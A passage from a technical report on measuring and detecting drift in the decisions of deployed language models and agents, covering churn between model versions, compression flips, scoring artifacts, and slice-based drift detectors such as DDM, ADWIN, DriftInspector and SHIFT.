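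The floor also depends on the system. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command at temperature zero, 1.3% of results changed. Switching the hardware or the serving software, which in theory should not affect the model's outputs, changed 2.4–2.8%. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) studied a much smaller model that reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in one pass. None of its 2,294 decisions changed on reruns. An agent probably has a higher floor than either system, because a random difference in an early step can change the steps that follow.

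To separate drift from noise, the shop should rerun both versions, not just the old one. Let p and q be the probabilities that the old and new versions get a case right. Then, averaging over cases and over many runs,

churn between versions − mean of the two noise floors = average of (p − q)²

For example, if p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the two versions give different results 50% of the time. This equals the old version's floor, so a comparison with that floor alone would suggest no change. But the new version's floor is 18%, so the mean of the two floors is 34% and the excess is 16 percentage points, or (0.9 − 0.5)².

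The same calculation works for decisions without known right answers. If the agent can approve, refuse or escalate, the excess disagreement equals half the average over cases x of Σₐ (π(a | x) − π′(a | x))², where π(a | x) and π′(a | x) are the probabilities that the old and new versions choose action a in case x.

Because the differences are squared, churn is more sensitive to large changes on a few requests than to small changes on many. If the agent becomes 10 points less likely to be right on every request, accuracy falls by 10 points but the excess churn is only 1 point. If 5% of requests become 80 points less likely to be answered correctly and another 5% become 80 points more likely, accuracy stays the same but the excess churn is 6.4 points. A shop that tracked only churn could therefore miss a mild decline that affected every request.

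Excess churn shows that something changed, but not which requests were affected. To find out which, the shop has to run each request several times on each version and compare the pass rates. It can then check the whole procedure by label permutation. For each request, it pools the results from both versions and randomly splits them into two groups labeled "old" and "new". It repeats this many times and runs the full analysis each time. Because the labels are now random, any changes the analysis finds are false alarms, and their number shows how many to expect by chance.

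The number of runs limits which changes this comparison can detect. With three runs per version, even a change from three right answers to three wrong ones gives a p-value of 0.1 in Fisher's exact test, the standard test for comparing two small sets of yes-or-no results. With four runs per version, a total reversal is statistically significant before any correction for the number of requests tested, but partial changes need many more runs.

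### Changes that persist over repeated runs

Xu and Wu ran the largest experiment of this kind, which, as mentioned earlier, found regressions behind a rising average. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, running each question 50 times on each model with the same settings. The questions came from three benchmarks, covering graduate-level knowledge (500 questions), olympiad mathematics (100) and instruction following (300). Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably better or worse if its pass rate changed by at least 20 points and the difference was significant after correcting for the number of questions.

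| Upgrade | Benchmark | Net change (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
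| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The total rose in six of the nine comparisons, and in each of those the upgrade made 4.4–8.3% of questions reliably worse. In the three where the total fell, 6.7–10.7% became reliably better. Noise does not explain these changes, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, at least 95% of the shuffles in every comparison produced no reliable changes.

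Some changes reversed at the next upgrade. In mathematics, 23% of questions changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol. In at least one slice, the 57 medical questions, accuracy also reversed, falling by 3.2 points at the first upgrade and rising by 6.2 at the second. A monitor that compared Sol only with GPT-5.4 would have missed a problem that users of GPT-5.5 may have noticed.

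The experiment also shows that comparing one run per version is unreliable. Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 runs at random for each question and model. Across the nine comparisons, 202 results had become reliably worse. In the single runs, 87 of these went from right to wrong, 105 stayed the same and 10 went from wrong to right. The single runs showed 175 changes from right to wrong in total, but only 87 of these were reliable regressions.

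These percentages probably overstate what a typical company would see. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, because other questions reveal little, and they rejected several popular benchmarks that had too few. A refund agent with mostly routine cases would presumably show less churn after a similar upgrade. On the other hand, the 20-point threshold excludes smaller real changes, and 8–25% of questions in each comparison were inconclusive.

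Smaller open models show a similar pattern, although the evidence is weaker. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but results changed reliably on 21% of questions. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, with reliable changes on 28% of questions.

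Cacioli borrowed the method from clinical psychology, where therapists use a "reliable change index" to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than the measurement error. The index divides the change in a question's pass rate by the standard error of the difference, and a value above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as reliable. But Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions in a pair of models, and over half of the questions were always right or always wrong in both models. These stable questions lower the average error. For the Llama pair, a drop from nine right answers in ten to seven counted as reliable. A question with a constant pass rate of 80% would change by at least that much by chance in roughly 40% of comparisons.

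Regression to the mean adds to the problem. A question that Llama 3 happened to get wrong all ten times can only stay the same or improve. Among the questions with the lowest initial pass rates, 163 improved and none got worse, and among those with the highest, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli points out that regression to the mean cannot explain why Llama declined mainly in physics and Qwen in law, so some of the change is probably real.

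Label permutation should have shown how much of the change was noise. For Qwen, 254 questions got worse, which is within the 299 that chance could produce, and 306 improved, which is just above it. However, Cacioli seems to have swapped the labels on all ten runs of a question together. This keeps the size of each change and randomizes only its direction, so it tests whether improvements outnumber declines, not whether there is more change than noise would produce. The Llama counts are also inconsistent, because this test lists 321 improvements and 270 declines, or 591 changes, while churn of 21% corresponds to about 426.

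For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the repeated runs with a single run at temperature zero. The single runs missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions classed as reliably changed. They showed 329 changes, of which 83 (25%) were not classed as reliable. The repeated runs used a temperature of 0.7, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, the miss rate is close to that in Xu and Wu's study, where single runs missed 51% of reliable changes.

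### Balanced changes in compressed models

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the practice of counting changed answers in compressed language models. Their measure, "flips", is the same as churn in correctness. They applied six compression schemes to several models and tested the compressed models on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original models' accuracy, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

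Across Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, the median churn was 12.0%, more than five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the results on some questions had changed. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of the questions went from right to wrong and 17.17% went from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives p = 1 for that case, although about a third of the results had changed.

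That case had only 198 questions, 34 of which changed in each direction, and small tests produce exact ties more easily. The model was also an early compressed version made by the community. Newer compressed models had a median churn of 4.8%, some of which may be rerun noise like the 1–3% that Kübler and colleagues measured. But in both generations, the net change understated churn by a factor of about 5.

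Compression corrects about as many of a model's answers as it makes wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. Compression changes the probabilities slightly, which easily flips an answer with a narrow margin, and wrong answers tend to have narrower margins than right ones. In one compressed version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of the right ones did. With four options, a changed wrong answer also has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right, and usually slightly more.

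This balance is harder to reach for an agent that is right 90% of the time, because its wrong decisions would have to turn right at nine times the rate at which its right decisions turn wrong. Random disturbance can do this only if most of the errors are close calls. Balanced churn in a very accurate agent is therefore more likely to come from a systematic change, such as a new instruction that fixes one kind of request and breaks another.

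Researchers disagree about whether flips matter when accuracy holds. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should imitate the original, so every flip departs from that goal. They also found that models with many flips did worse in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4. Kübler and colleagues object that flips occur even when nothing has changed, and that a high flip rate does not imply a worse model. In their tests, two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B had similar flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second lost accuracy, a highly significant decline of 0.8 points.

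In drift detection, churn is a poor guide to whether a model got worse, which is what Kübler and colleagues want to know. An owner who wants to know whether an agent decides differently should look at churn, after subtracting the noise floor. Repeated runs and label permutation supply the baseline that Kübler and colleagues say is missing for flips.

Churn can also differ between demographic groups in ways the total hides. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models under 11 compression methods and found that stereotyping could increase for some groups and decrease for others while overall bias scores stayed stable. To find such patterns, the shop would have to sort its changed decisions by slice as well as count them.

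### The prime-number test of 2023

The best-known comparison of two versions of a commercial model shows how much overall accuracy can depend on the choice of cases. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On one task, saying whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated.

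All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the models were mostly guessing. GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so its apparent collapse in mathematical ability was a change in its usual answer. GPT-3.5 had switched in the other direction.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If its results on primes stayed the same, it must have been right on about 70% of the composites in March and nearly all of them in June. This makes it possible to work out the total for other mixes:

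| Share of primes in the test | March | June | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95 |
| 50% | 84.0% | 51.1% | −33 |
| 24% | 77% | 77% | 0 |
| 11% | 73% | 89% | +16 |

About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range used in the test, are prime. On numbers picked at random from that range, the June version would have scored higher. If 24% of the test numbers had been prime, both versions would have had the same overall score, and the change would have been hidden.

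The choice of composites also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded those with a factor below 30, so the model could not rely on shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites, many of which are even and easy to recognize. That probably explains why the March version did fairly well on their composites. On an equal mix of primes and the harder composites, GPT-4 would have been right about half the time in both months, even though nearly all of its answers had reversed.

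Similarly, a refund agent could go from approving almost every doubtful claim to refusing almost every one, and if half of those claims were valid, its accuracy on them would stay near 50%. Separate accuracy figures for valid and invalid claims would expose the change. So would the approval rate, which needs no labels. In the prime-number test with an equal mix of primes and non-primes, the share of "prime" answers fell from about 64% to about 1%. Another sign was that GPT-4's average reply on the original primes shrank from 821 characters to 4, because the June version no longer wrote out any steps.

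Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires in its initial training, from behavior, which later fine-tuning can alter easily and often. They concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed but found no evidence that it had lost capability, which was a fair correction to the headlines. They acknowledge that the distinction matters less to the owner of a deployed system, because either kind of change can break an application.

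Chen and colleagues also gave an early example of answers changing while the overall score stayed nearly the same. GPT-4's accuracy on 467 visual puzzles rose by about 2 percentage points between the March and June versions. The two versions gave identical outputs on more than 90% of the puzzles, but the June version failed on some that the March version had solved. Each version attempted each puzzle only once, so some of these failures may have been noise.

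### When the scoring changes

Even on the same cases, the results depend on the scoring method. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write programs and submitted its replies directly to an automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which made the programs invalid, although the prompt asked for the code only. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks in a later analysis, the June share rose to about 70%, well above the March figure.

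Xu and Wu found the same kind of discrepancy by scoring their instruction-following results in two ways. The strict score requires exact compliance with the instructions, and the loose score allows superficial differences in format. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04, so nearly all of the decline was in formatting. An employee can ignore a stray symbol in a refund decision, but a payment system that expects an exact format may reject the decision.

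The scorer can also change while the model's output stays the same. In one example from Singh's study, a small Qwen model answered 1,000 school mathematics problems. The evaluation software has two filters for finding the final answer in a reply. The strict filter rejected 617 replies, often because the model had written a dollar sign before the number, but Singh's own answer reader marked 336 of those as correct. Changing the extraction method raised reported accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

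In a smaller test with 200 problems, switching between the two filters changed 91 results (45.5%), all in the same direction, because the loose filter accepted every answer that the strict one did. Replacing the model with a compressed version changed 28.7% on average. This was one model on one task, but it shows that changing a scoring rule can produce more churn than changing the model. If all the churn after a software update runs in one direction, that is a reason to check the scorer first.

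The safest precaution is to keep the agent's raw outputs and score both versions with the same rule. If the shop uses a language model as its grader, it can also have the grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of old decisions. Because the decisions don't change, any shift in the marks beyond the grader's noise floor must come from a change in the grader.

### From benchmark questions to an agent's cases

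A refund agent works through several steps, and two acceptable runs may differ in the steps they take, so the shop has to decide what counts as the same result. Benchmarks largely avoid this problem because each question has one known answer and the task ends with the model's reply. For refunds, the final decision and the amount paid are natural things to compare. Comparing the exact sequence of tool calls would produce far more churn, much of it harmless.

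A right-or-wrong score leaves out changes from one wrong decision to another, and these can be common. Including them would have raised the rate of changed answers that Dutta and colleagues reported on multiple-choice tests by 20–40%.

A model's confidence can change substantially even when its decisions hardly do. When Khan and Tiwari deleted six layers from their small decision model, only 0.9% of its decisions on familiar kinds of cases changed. But the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy grew from 5.9% to 39.2%. An agent that escalates cases whenever such a model's confidence falls below a threshold could therefore begin to escalate very different ones.

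The amount of change measured also depends on the test cases. The same deletion altered 9.1% of decisions on unfamiliar public benchmark questions, ten times the share on familiar cases. A milder change, storing the numbers at half precision, altered 0.2% of familiar decisions and 2.2% of unfamiliar ones. The model performed close to chance on the unfamiliar questions, so many of its decisions there were probably close calls. Even so, a shop that tests only familiar, routine requests may underestimate how much an update affects new kinds of claims.

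Repeated runs of an agent require a lot of computation. Running 1,000 requests 50 times on each of two versions takes 100,000 complete runs, each with several model calls and a simulated set of tools. Kübler and colleagues suggest reducing the number of runs by leaving out cases that are unlikely to flip. They ran a benchmark of 12,032 questions ten times with some randomness and found 5,604 whose results never changed. A reduced set of 6,807 questions still contained 86–89% of the changes that two kinds of compression caused.

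This works for compression because small disturbances mostly affect close calls. It is riskier for agents, whose instructions can change. If someone adds a rule that every claim above $300 needs a photo, the agent may start refusing requests that the old version approved in every run. The shortcut would remove those requests, so the shop should keep a random sample of them in its test set.

Before undoing an update, the shop still has to read the changed decisions, since some changes, like the new rule on photos, may be deliberate. Sixty scattered regressions on borderline claims may be acceptable if the update also brings sixty recoveries, but sixty wrongful refusals of first-time customers probably are not.

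## Experiments that plant drift in subgroups or search for it

The shop can replay old requests through two versions of an agent only if it has both. The provider may have withdrawn the old one, or nobody may know that the agent changed. The shop then has only live decisions from which to notice that, say, the agent has started rejecting valid claims from first-time customers. Researchers test monitors for this task by planting drift. They take data in which nothing has changed, alter one subgroup from a known date, and count how often the monitor raises an alarm. Almost all of these experiments use classifiers that make one prediction per case. The statistics apply to any decision that the shop can mark right or wrong, but detection rates for an agent could be quite different.

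### Detectors that watch the whole stream

DDM (Drift Detection Method), published in 2004, follows the error rate of the whole stream. After i cases with error rate pᵢ, the standard deviation of that rate is sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). As long as nothing changes, pᵢ + sᵢ tends to fall, and DDM records the values at its lowest point as p_min and s_min. The manual page for a common implementation, scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, gives two rules:

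warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

Suppose the refund agent has handled 10,000 requests with a 10% error rate. Its accuracy on Spanish requests, which make up 2% of the total, then falls from 90% to 60%. At that point s_min is 0.3 points, and DDM raises an alarm when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches 10.9%. But the overall error rate rises to just 10.6%, so the alarm would sound only by chance. Even the warning would take about 28,000 more requests, partly because pᵢ still includes all the requests from before the change. If the shop ran DDM on Spanish requests alone, the alarm would come after about 32 of them, or about 1,600 requests in all languages.

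*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which doesn't require users to guess in advance how fast a change will come. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and checks many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the oldest results until they no longer do. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. ADWIN saves memory by storing only sums and variances for blocks of results (*Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*).

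ADWIN avoids DDM's problem with old cases, but it is still affected by dilution. An ordinary test needs about 40,000 cases per period to detect the 0.6-point fall in the total. ADWIN needs more because it makes many comparisons and therefore needs a stricter threshold for each.

In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) measured how small a slice can be before such detectors miss drift in it. They generated artificial loan applications and used a known rule to decide approval from attributes such as age and salary. They trained a small decision tree on 10,000 applications, then ran it on 200 batches of 1,000 more. In half of the runs, a different approval rule gradually replaced the first one inside a random slice covering 1% to 100% of applications. They tested DDM and three related detectors, including HDDM,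 which uses a different statistical bound, and EDDM, which tracks the distance between errors.

All four were nearly perfect when the slice covered about 10% of applications or more, and none did well on much smaller slices. False alarms did not depend on slice size, so the failures on small slices were missed drifts. In one example, accuracy in a 2% slice fell to zero while overall accuracy fell by about 2 points.

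The 10% figure does not establish a general limit, because these drifts were severe. A 10% slice that loses 80 points of accuracy lowers overall accuracy by 8 points, but one that loses 5 points lowers it by half a point, which the same detectors would probably miss. The benchmark may also understate how well the detectors work on small slices. Two approval rules can agree on most applications in a narrow slice, so replacing one with the other changes few decisions there, but the benchmark still counts a miss if the detector raises no alarm.

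### How DriftInspector monitors many slices at once

Giobergia and colleagues, whose paper opens with the income-bracket example, developed DriftInspector to track every slice above a minimum size. It describes each case by attribute-value pairs, such as "language = Spanish" or "seller = outside". An algorithm then lists every combination of pairs that covers at least a chosen share of the training data (1% in the main experiments). This is feasible because a combination can't be more common than any of its parts. If outside sellers of kettles account for 0.5% of requests, the algorithm can skip all narrower slices within that group.

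The next step is to find out which cases belong to which slices. DriftInspector builds one table of cases and their attributes (P), with a 1 for each attribute a case has, and one table of slices and the attributes that define them (G). In G, each of a slice's k attributes has weight 1/k. The membership matrix is

M = ⌊P Gᵀ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the slice of Spanish requests about outside sellers' goods, each attribute has weight ½. A request with both attributes gets ½ + ½ = 1 and belongs to the slice, while a request with only one gets ½, which rounds down to 0. Multiplying M by the list of right and wrong decisions gives the counts for all slices together. The method was about 100 times faster than applying the next-fastest detector to each slice separately.

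DriftInspector then compares a reference window with a current window. If a slice has a right and b wrong decisions in one window, the estimated accuracy and its variance are

μ = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

ν = (a + 1)(b + 1) / [(a + b + 2)² (a + b + 3)]

These are the mean and variance of a Beta distribution, which describes what the counts imply about the true accuracy if every value was equally plausible beforehand. The test statistic is the change in estimated accuracy divided by its standard error:

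t = |μ_ref − μ_cur| / √(ν_ref + ν_cur)

DriftInspector raises an alarm if t exceeds 5 in any slice. The whole population is one of the slices, so the method also tests for overall change.

If accuracy on Spanish requests falls from 90 out of 100 to 60 out of 100, t is 5.1 and the alarm goes off. With half as many requests and the same percentages, t is only 3.6. The formulas also prevent tiny slices from causing alarms, since a fall from 3 correct out of 3 to 0 out of 3 gives t = 2.6.

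### Planted drift in census and photo data

Giobergia and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. Adult contains US census records of 48,842 people, which a classifier uses to predict each person's income bracket. At the 1% minimum, Adult yields 192,099 slices. The researchers planted drift in it by reversing the correct answers for a growing share of one random slice. CelebA contains 205,599 celebrity photos with labeled features and yields 26,597 slices. They planted drift in CelebA by blurring the photos in one slice. For each slice size, they did up to 50 runs with drift and the same number without.

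| Detector | Missed drifts, Adult | False alarms, Adult | Missed drifts, CelebA | False alarms, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0% |
| DDM | 25.3% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 6.7% |
| Page-Hinkley | 26.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 56.6% |
| ADWIN | 45.4% | 0% | 24.3% | 0% |
| HDDM | 45.6% | 2.4% | 20.8% | 8.3% |

Page-Hinkley is an older test that adds up deviations from the average. It missed slightly fewer drifts than DriftInspector on CelebA, but it raised a false alarm in more than half of the runs that had no drift.

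These rates are averages over slices of different sizes. As in the synthetic benchmark, all the methods were nearly perfect on Adult once the slice reached about 10% of cases, so the differences come from smaller slices. DriftInspector also has difficulty detecting drift in the smallest slices. Each window held about 4,070 people, so a 1% slice had about 41 people. Accuracy in such a slice would have to fall from 90% to about 41% for t to reach 5.

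DriftInspector probably did somewhat better in this experiment than it would in real use. The planted slices were built from the same attributes that the method uses to build its slices, whereas real drift could follow something the shop doesn't record, such as whether the customer sounds angry. The threshold of 5 also came from the Adult experiments, where it gave the best balance between detections and false alarms for slices below 10%. On one of four artificial streams in which drift affected all cases, the same threshold led to false alarms in 45% of the runs without drift. A shop could choose its own threshold by planting drift in old refund records.

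DriftInspector detects that something changed more reliably than it identifies the affected slice. In one CelebA run, the blur affected young people with big lips, lipstick and wavy hair, who made up 7.5% of the test photos. That slice ranked only 17th by t. Many of the slices ranked above it were narrower versions of the same group, such as those members who also had heavy makeup and an oval face. Removing slices whose extra attributes barely changed t moved the planted slice up to second place.

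*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) measures this difficulty on a simpler problem, an input shift affecting two of five categories. With 500 cases per window, the test detected the shift decisively but identified exactly the two affected categories only 61% of the time. This rose to 83% with 1,000 cases and 98% with 5,000.

DriftInspector also found a drift that nobody had planted. A spam filter was trained on the earliest third of 33,716 emails, mostly from the energy company Enron. The share of legitimate emails it flagged did not rise overall as time passed, but among those containing "date" or "schedule", it rose from about zero to over 80%. A manual check showed that the company had begun sending automated internal emails with those words. The filter had not changed, so the drift came from a change in the emails within that subgroup.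 A shop that saw the same pattern would still have to find out whether its agent was responsible.

### False alarms when testing thousands of slices

If nothing has changed, a single comparison gives a t above 1.96 about 5% of the time. With 192,099 independent slices, that would produce about 9,600 false alarms. At a threshold of 5, the expected number is about 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 10%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would set the threshold at about 5.15, close to the value Giobergia and colleagues found by experiment.

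Detecting the Spanish decline with 80% power takes about 29 Spanish requests per period at a threshold of 1.96 and about 125 at the stricter threshold of 5. Searching 192,099 slices instead of one therefore requires only about 4.3 times as many cases in the slice that changed.

A shop that can tolerate a few false leads could instead control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported slices that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of L slices from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r for which

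p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q × r / L

and reports the first r slices. Here q is the tolerated rate. For example, suppose that the shop tests 20 slices with q = 10%, and that the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, with the rest above 0.1. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure reports four slices. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would report two, and no correction at all would report five at the 5% level.

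These calculations treat the slices as independent, but DriftInspector's slices overlap heavily. Overlap makes false alarms cluster without changing their expected number. If the shop tested 1,000 copies of the same slice at the 5% level, it would average 50 false alarms a month, with 1,000 in one month out of 20 and none in the others. Overlap therefore makes a month without false alarms more likely. This may be one reason DriftInspector raised false alarms in only 1.6% of the Adult runs without drift, rather than the 10% that independence implies.

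The shop can account for overlap between slices with a form of label permutation, this time shuffling requests between January and October. Each request keeps its attributes, so the slices overlap just as they do in the real data. The shop then sets the threshold at the value that the largest t among all slices exceeds in only 5% of the shuffles.

Overlap causes more trouble for false-discovery control. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but not for every kind of overlap. Even where it holds, the false-discovery rate can mislead. One real drift in Spanish requests might show up in 300 overlapping slices, all of which count as correct discoveries. A 10% false-discovery rate would then allow about 33 false ones, and every slice that seems to show a second problem could be among them. The shop should merge slices that share most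 of their cases before it interprets the rate.

### SHIFT: where accuracy fell and why

DriftInspector finds slices where accuracy changed but does not explain the change. SHIFT, which Singh and colleagues used to examine the hospital readmission classifier, is meant to do both. The user first sets the smallest slice and the smallest decline worth detecting.

SHIFT's first stage looks for where accuracy fell. It splits the data in two and uses one part to estimate the error rate for each kind of case x before and after the change, Z₀(x) and Z₁(x). If τ is the largest decline the user will tolerate, the candidate slice consists of all cases for which

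Z₁(x) − Z₀(x) > τ

SHIFT then uses the other part of the data to test whether the decline in that slice is real. Because the search and the test use different cases, one test is enough for this slice, however many possibilities the search covered. A second search looks for slices in which the cases themselves became harder.

The disadvantage is that fewer cases remain for the test, and a poor estimate of Z₀ or Z₁ can produce the wrong slice. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each period, SHIFT detected a planted change in the right answers 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests for differences between datasets. SHIFT detected a planted input shift 94% of the time, but identified the affected slice with only 42% accuracy.

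The second stage of SHIFT identifies variables that could explain the decline. For each variable or group of variables, the starting hypothesis is that a change in it accounts for the decline in every slice, and it remains a possible explanation unless the data contradict that hypothesis. A small dataset may rule out very few explanations, so a long list can be a result of having too few cases.

In one test, Singh and colleagues trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance, then applied it to Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in a slice that covered half of the Louisiana data. The second stage pointed to demographic variables. The researchers then compared retraining the whole model with updating it only for the affected slice and those variables. AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with public insurance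 above a random person without it, rose from 69.2% to 73.0% with full retraining and to 74.8% with the targeted update. The confidence intervals for the two approaches overlap, so the targeted update may not be better overall. Full retraining also seemed to harm one subgroup, where its AUC was 41.8%, compared with 66.4% for the targeted update, though these estimates are very imprecise.

In the readmission study, SHIFT identified the number of emergency-department visits as an explanation both for harder cases and for changed outcomes. Singh and colleagues suggest that when one variable explains both, its definition may have changed. This idea led them to find the difference in data extraction between the two hospitals.

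SHIFT assumes that the model stays fixed. If the shop applied the first stage to an agent that had changed, Z₁ − Z₀ would combine changes in the agent's decisions with changes in the right answers. The first stage could still locate the affected requests, but the second stage would need a redesign before it could explain them.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a broader test, which checks whether the joint distribution of case features and correctness has changed and then looks for the subgroup with the largest difference. This can reveal a decline in one subgroup even when the average is unchanged. However, the joint distribution also changes when the patient mix changes, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that the model is doing worse.

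### Slices that nobody has named

All of these methods depend on recorded features. In 2020 the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the term "hidden stratification" for important subgroups that a dataset's labels do not identify. Their best-known example is a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients in the data already had a chest drain, the standard treatment. The overall score hid the classifier's much worse performance on patients without a drain, the ones who still need a diagnosis.

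Automatic slice discovery looks for such groups in the content of the cases. Typically, a model turns each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar content. An algorithm then groups nearby embeddings and looks for groups with many errors. For the refund agent, one group might be customers who describe a fault without using the word "broken".

The same groups can serve as slices in a drift monitor. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) compares a single ADWIN detector with a separate one for each cluster of cases. The detectors' windows kept growing in stable clusters and repeatedly collapsed in drifting ones. Random partitions and partitions by fixed rules helped less than clusters of similar cases, so dividing the stream into smaller parts was not enough by itself.

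*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) clusters the steps in agents' logs, such as messages and tool calls. The system embeds each step, groups the steps into clusters, and uses a language model to name the clusters from a small sample. It then assigns new steps to the nearest existing cluster. This requires no verdicts on whether the agent acted correctly, so it could quickly reveal that a refund agent has begun asking customers for the same photo twice, but not whether those customers' claims ended in the right decision. Dar warns that old clusters may not suit new behavior. An unfamiliar kind of step still goes to an existing cluster, where it may be hard to notice.

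*ProbeAgent* (2026) adds a check on descriptions of clusters of agent failures. A language model describes each cluster, and a judge model compares the description with the failures inside the cluster and the most similar ones outside it. The system accepts the description only if it fits every failure inside the cluster and none of the similar ones outside. It would reject "the agent makes mistakes with orders" because that also fits failures in other clusters.

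### How often discovered slices are real

Researchers often test slice discovery methods on data with planted slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a public benchmark with 886 such settings, on which its method beat three others. The usual measure is Precision@10. *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines it by pairing each planted slice with the discovered slice that matches it best, then counting how many of the discovered slice's ten most typical cases belong to the planted one.

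Planting slices shows whether a method finds known problems, but not whether the slices it reports are real. A method that returns 20 slices, one correct and 19 meaningless, can still get a perfect score if only one slice was planted. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that Precision@k does not assess the explanations a method proposes, and measures their precision and recall separately. Real data usually has no known slices to compare the results with. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that error slices have no ground truth and that the field has no standard evaluation. It also found that fixing one slice improved accuracy on others that shared some of its features, so a list of ten slices may describe only a few separate faults.

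Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested whether apparent error patterns hold up on new cases. They gave 115 questions about documents from a public benchmark to Claude Haiku 4.5 and compared its error rates on questions with and without various properties. In the half of the data used for discovery, error rates differed by at least 10 points for 20 of 34 properties. Only one difference was significant before correction for multiple tests, and none was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. That one difference shrank from 36 points in the discovery half to 5 in the other half.

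The samples were too small for this result to prove that all 20 patterns were false. In simulations with samples of the same size, the study's procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points only 3.8% of the time. The difference had to be about 46 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time. The procedure did work on a task with a strong built-in pattern, where the model made errors on 65% of questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. The study also covers error patterns at only one point in time. A drift monitor has to estimate error rates in two periods, so it needs even more data.

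Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, searched for differences between two versions of a model. They grouped prompts by topic and gave both versions the same prompts. For each group, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and proposed a difference. A second model then had to use that description to tell which version had written other answers, without knowing their source. The authors applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q = 5% to the results. The table shows how many proposed differences passed, on average over three runs:

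| Change to the model | Personality prompts (135 groups) | Prompts that may elicit stereotypes (50 groups) | Common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

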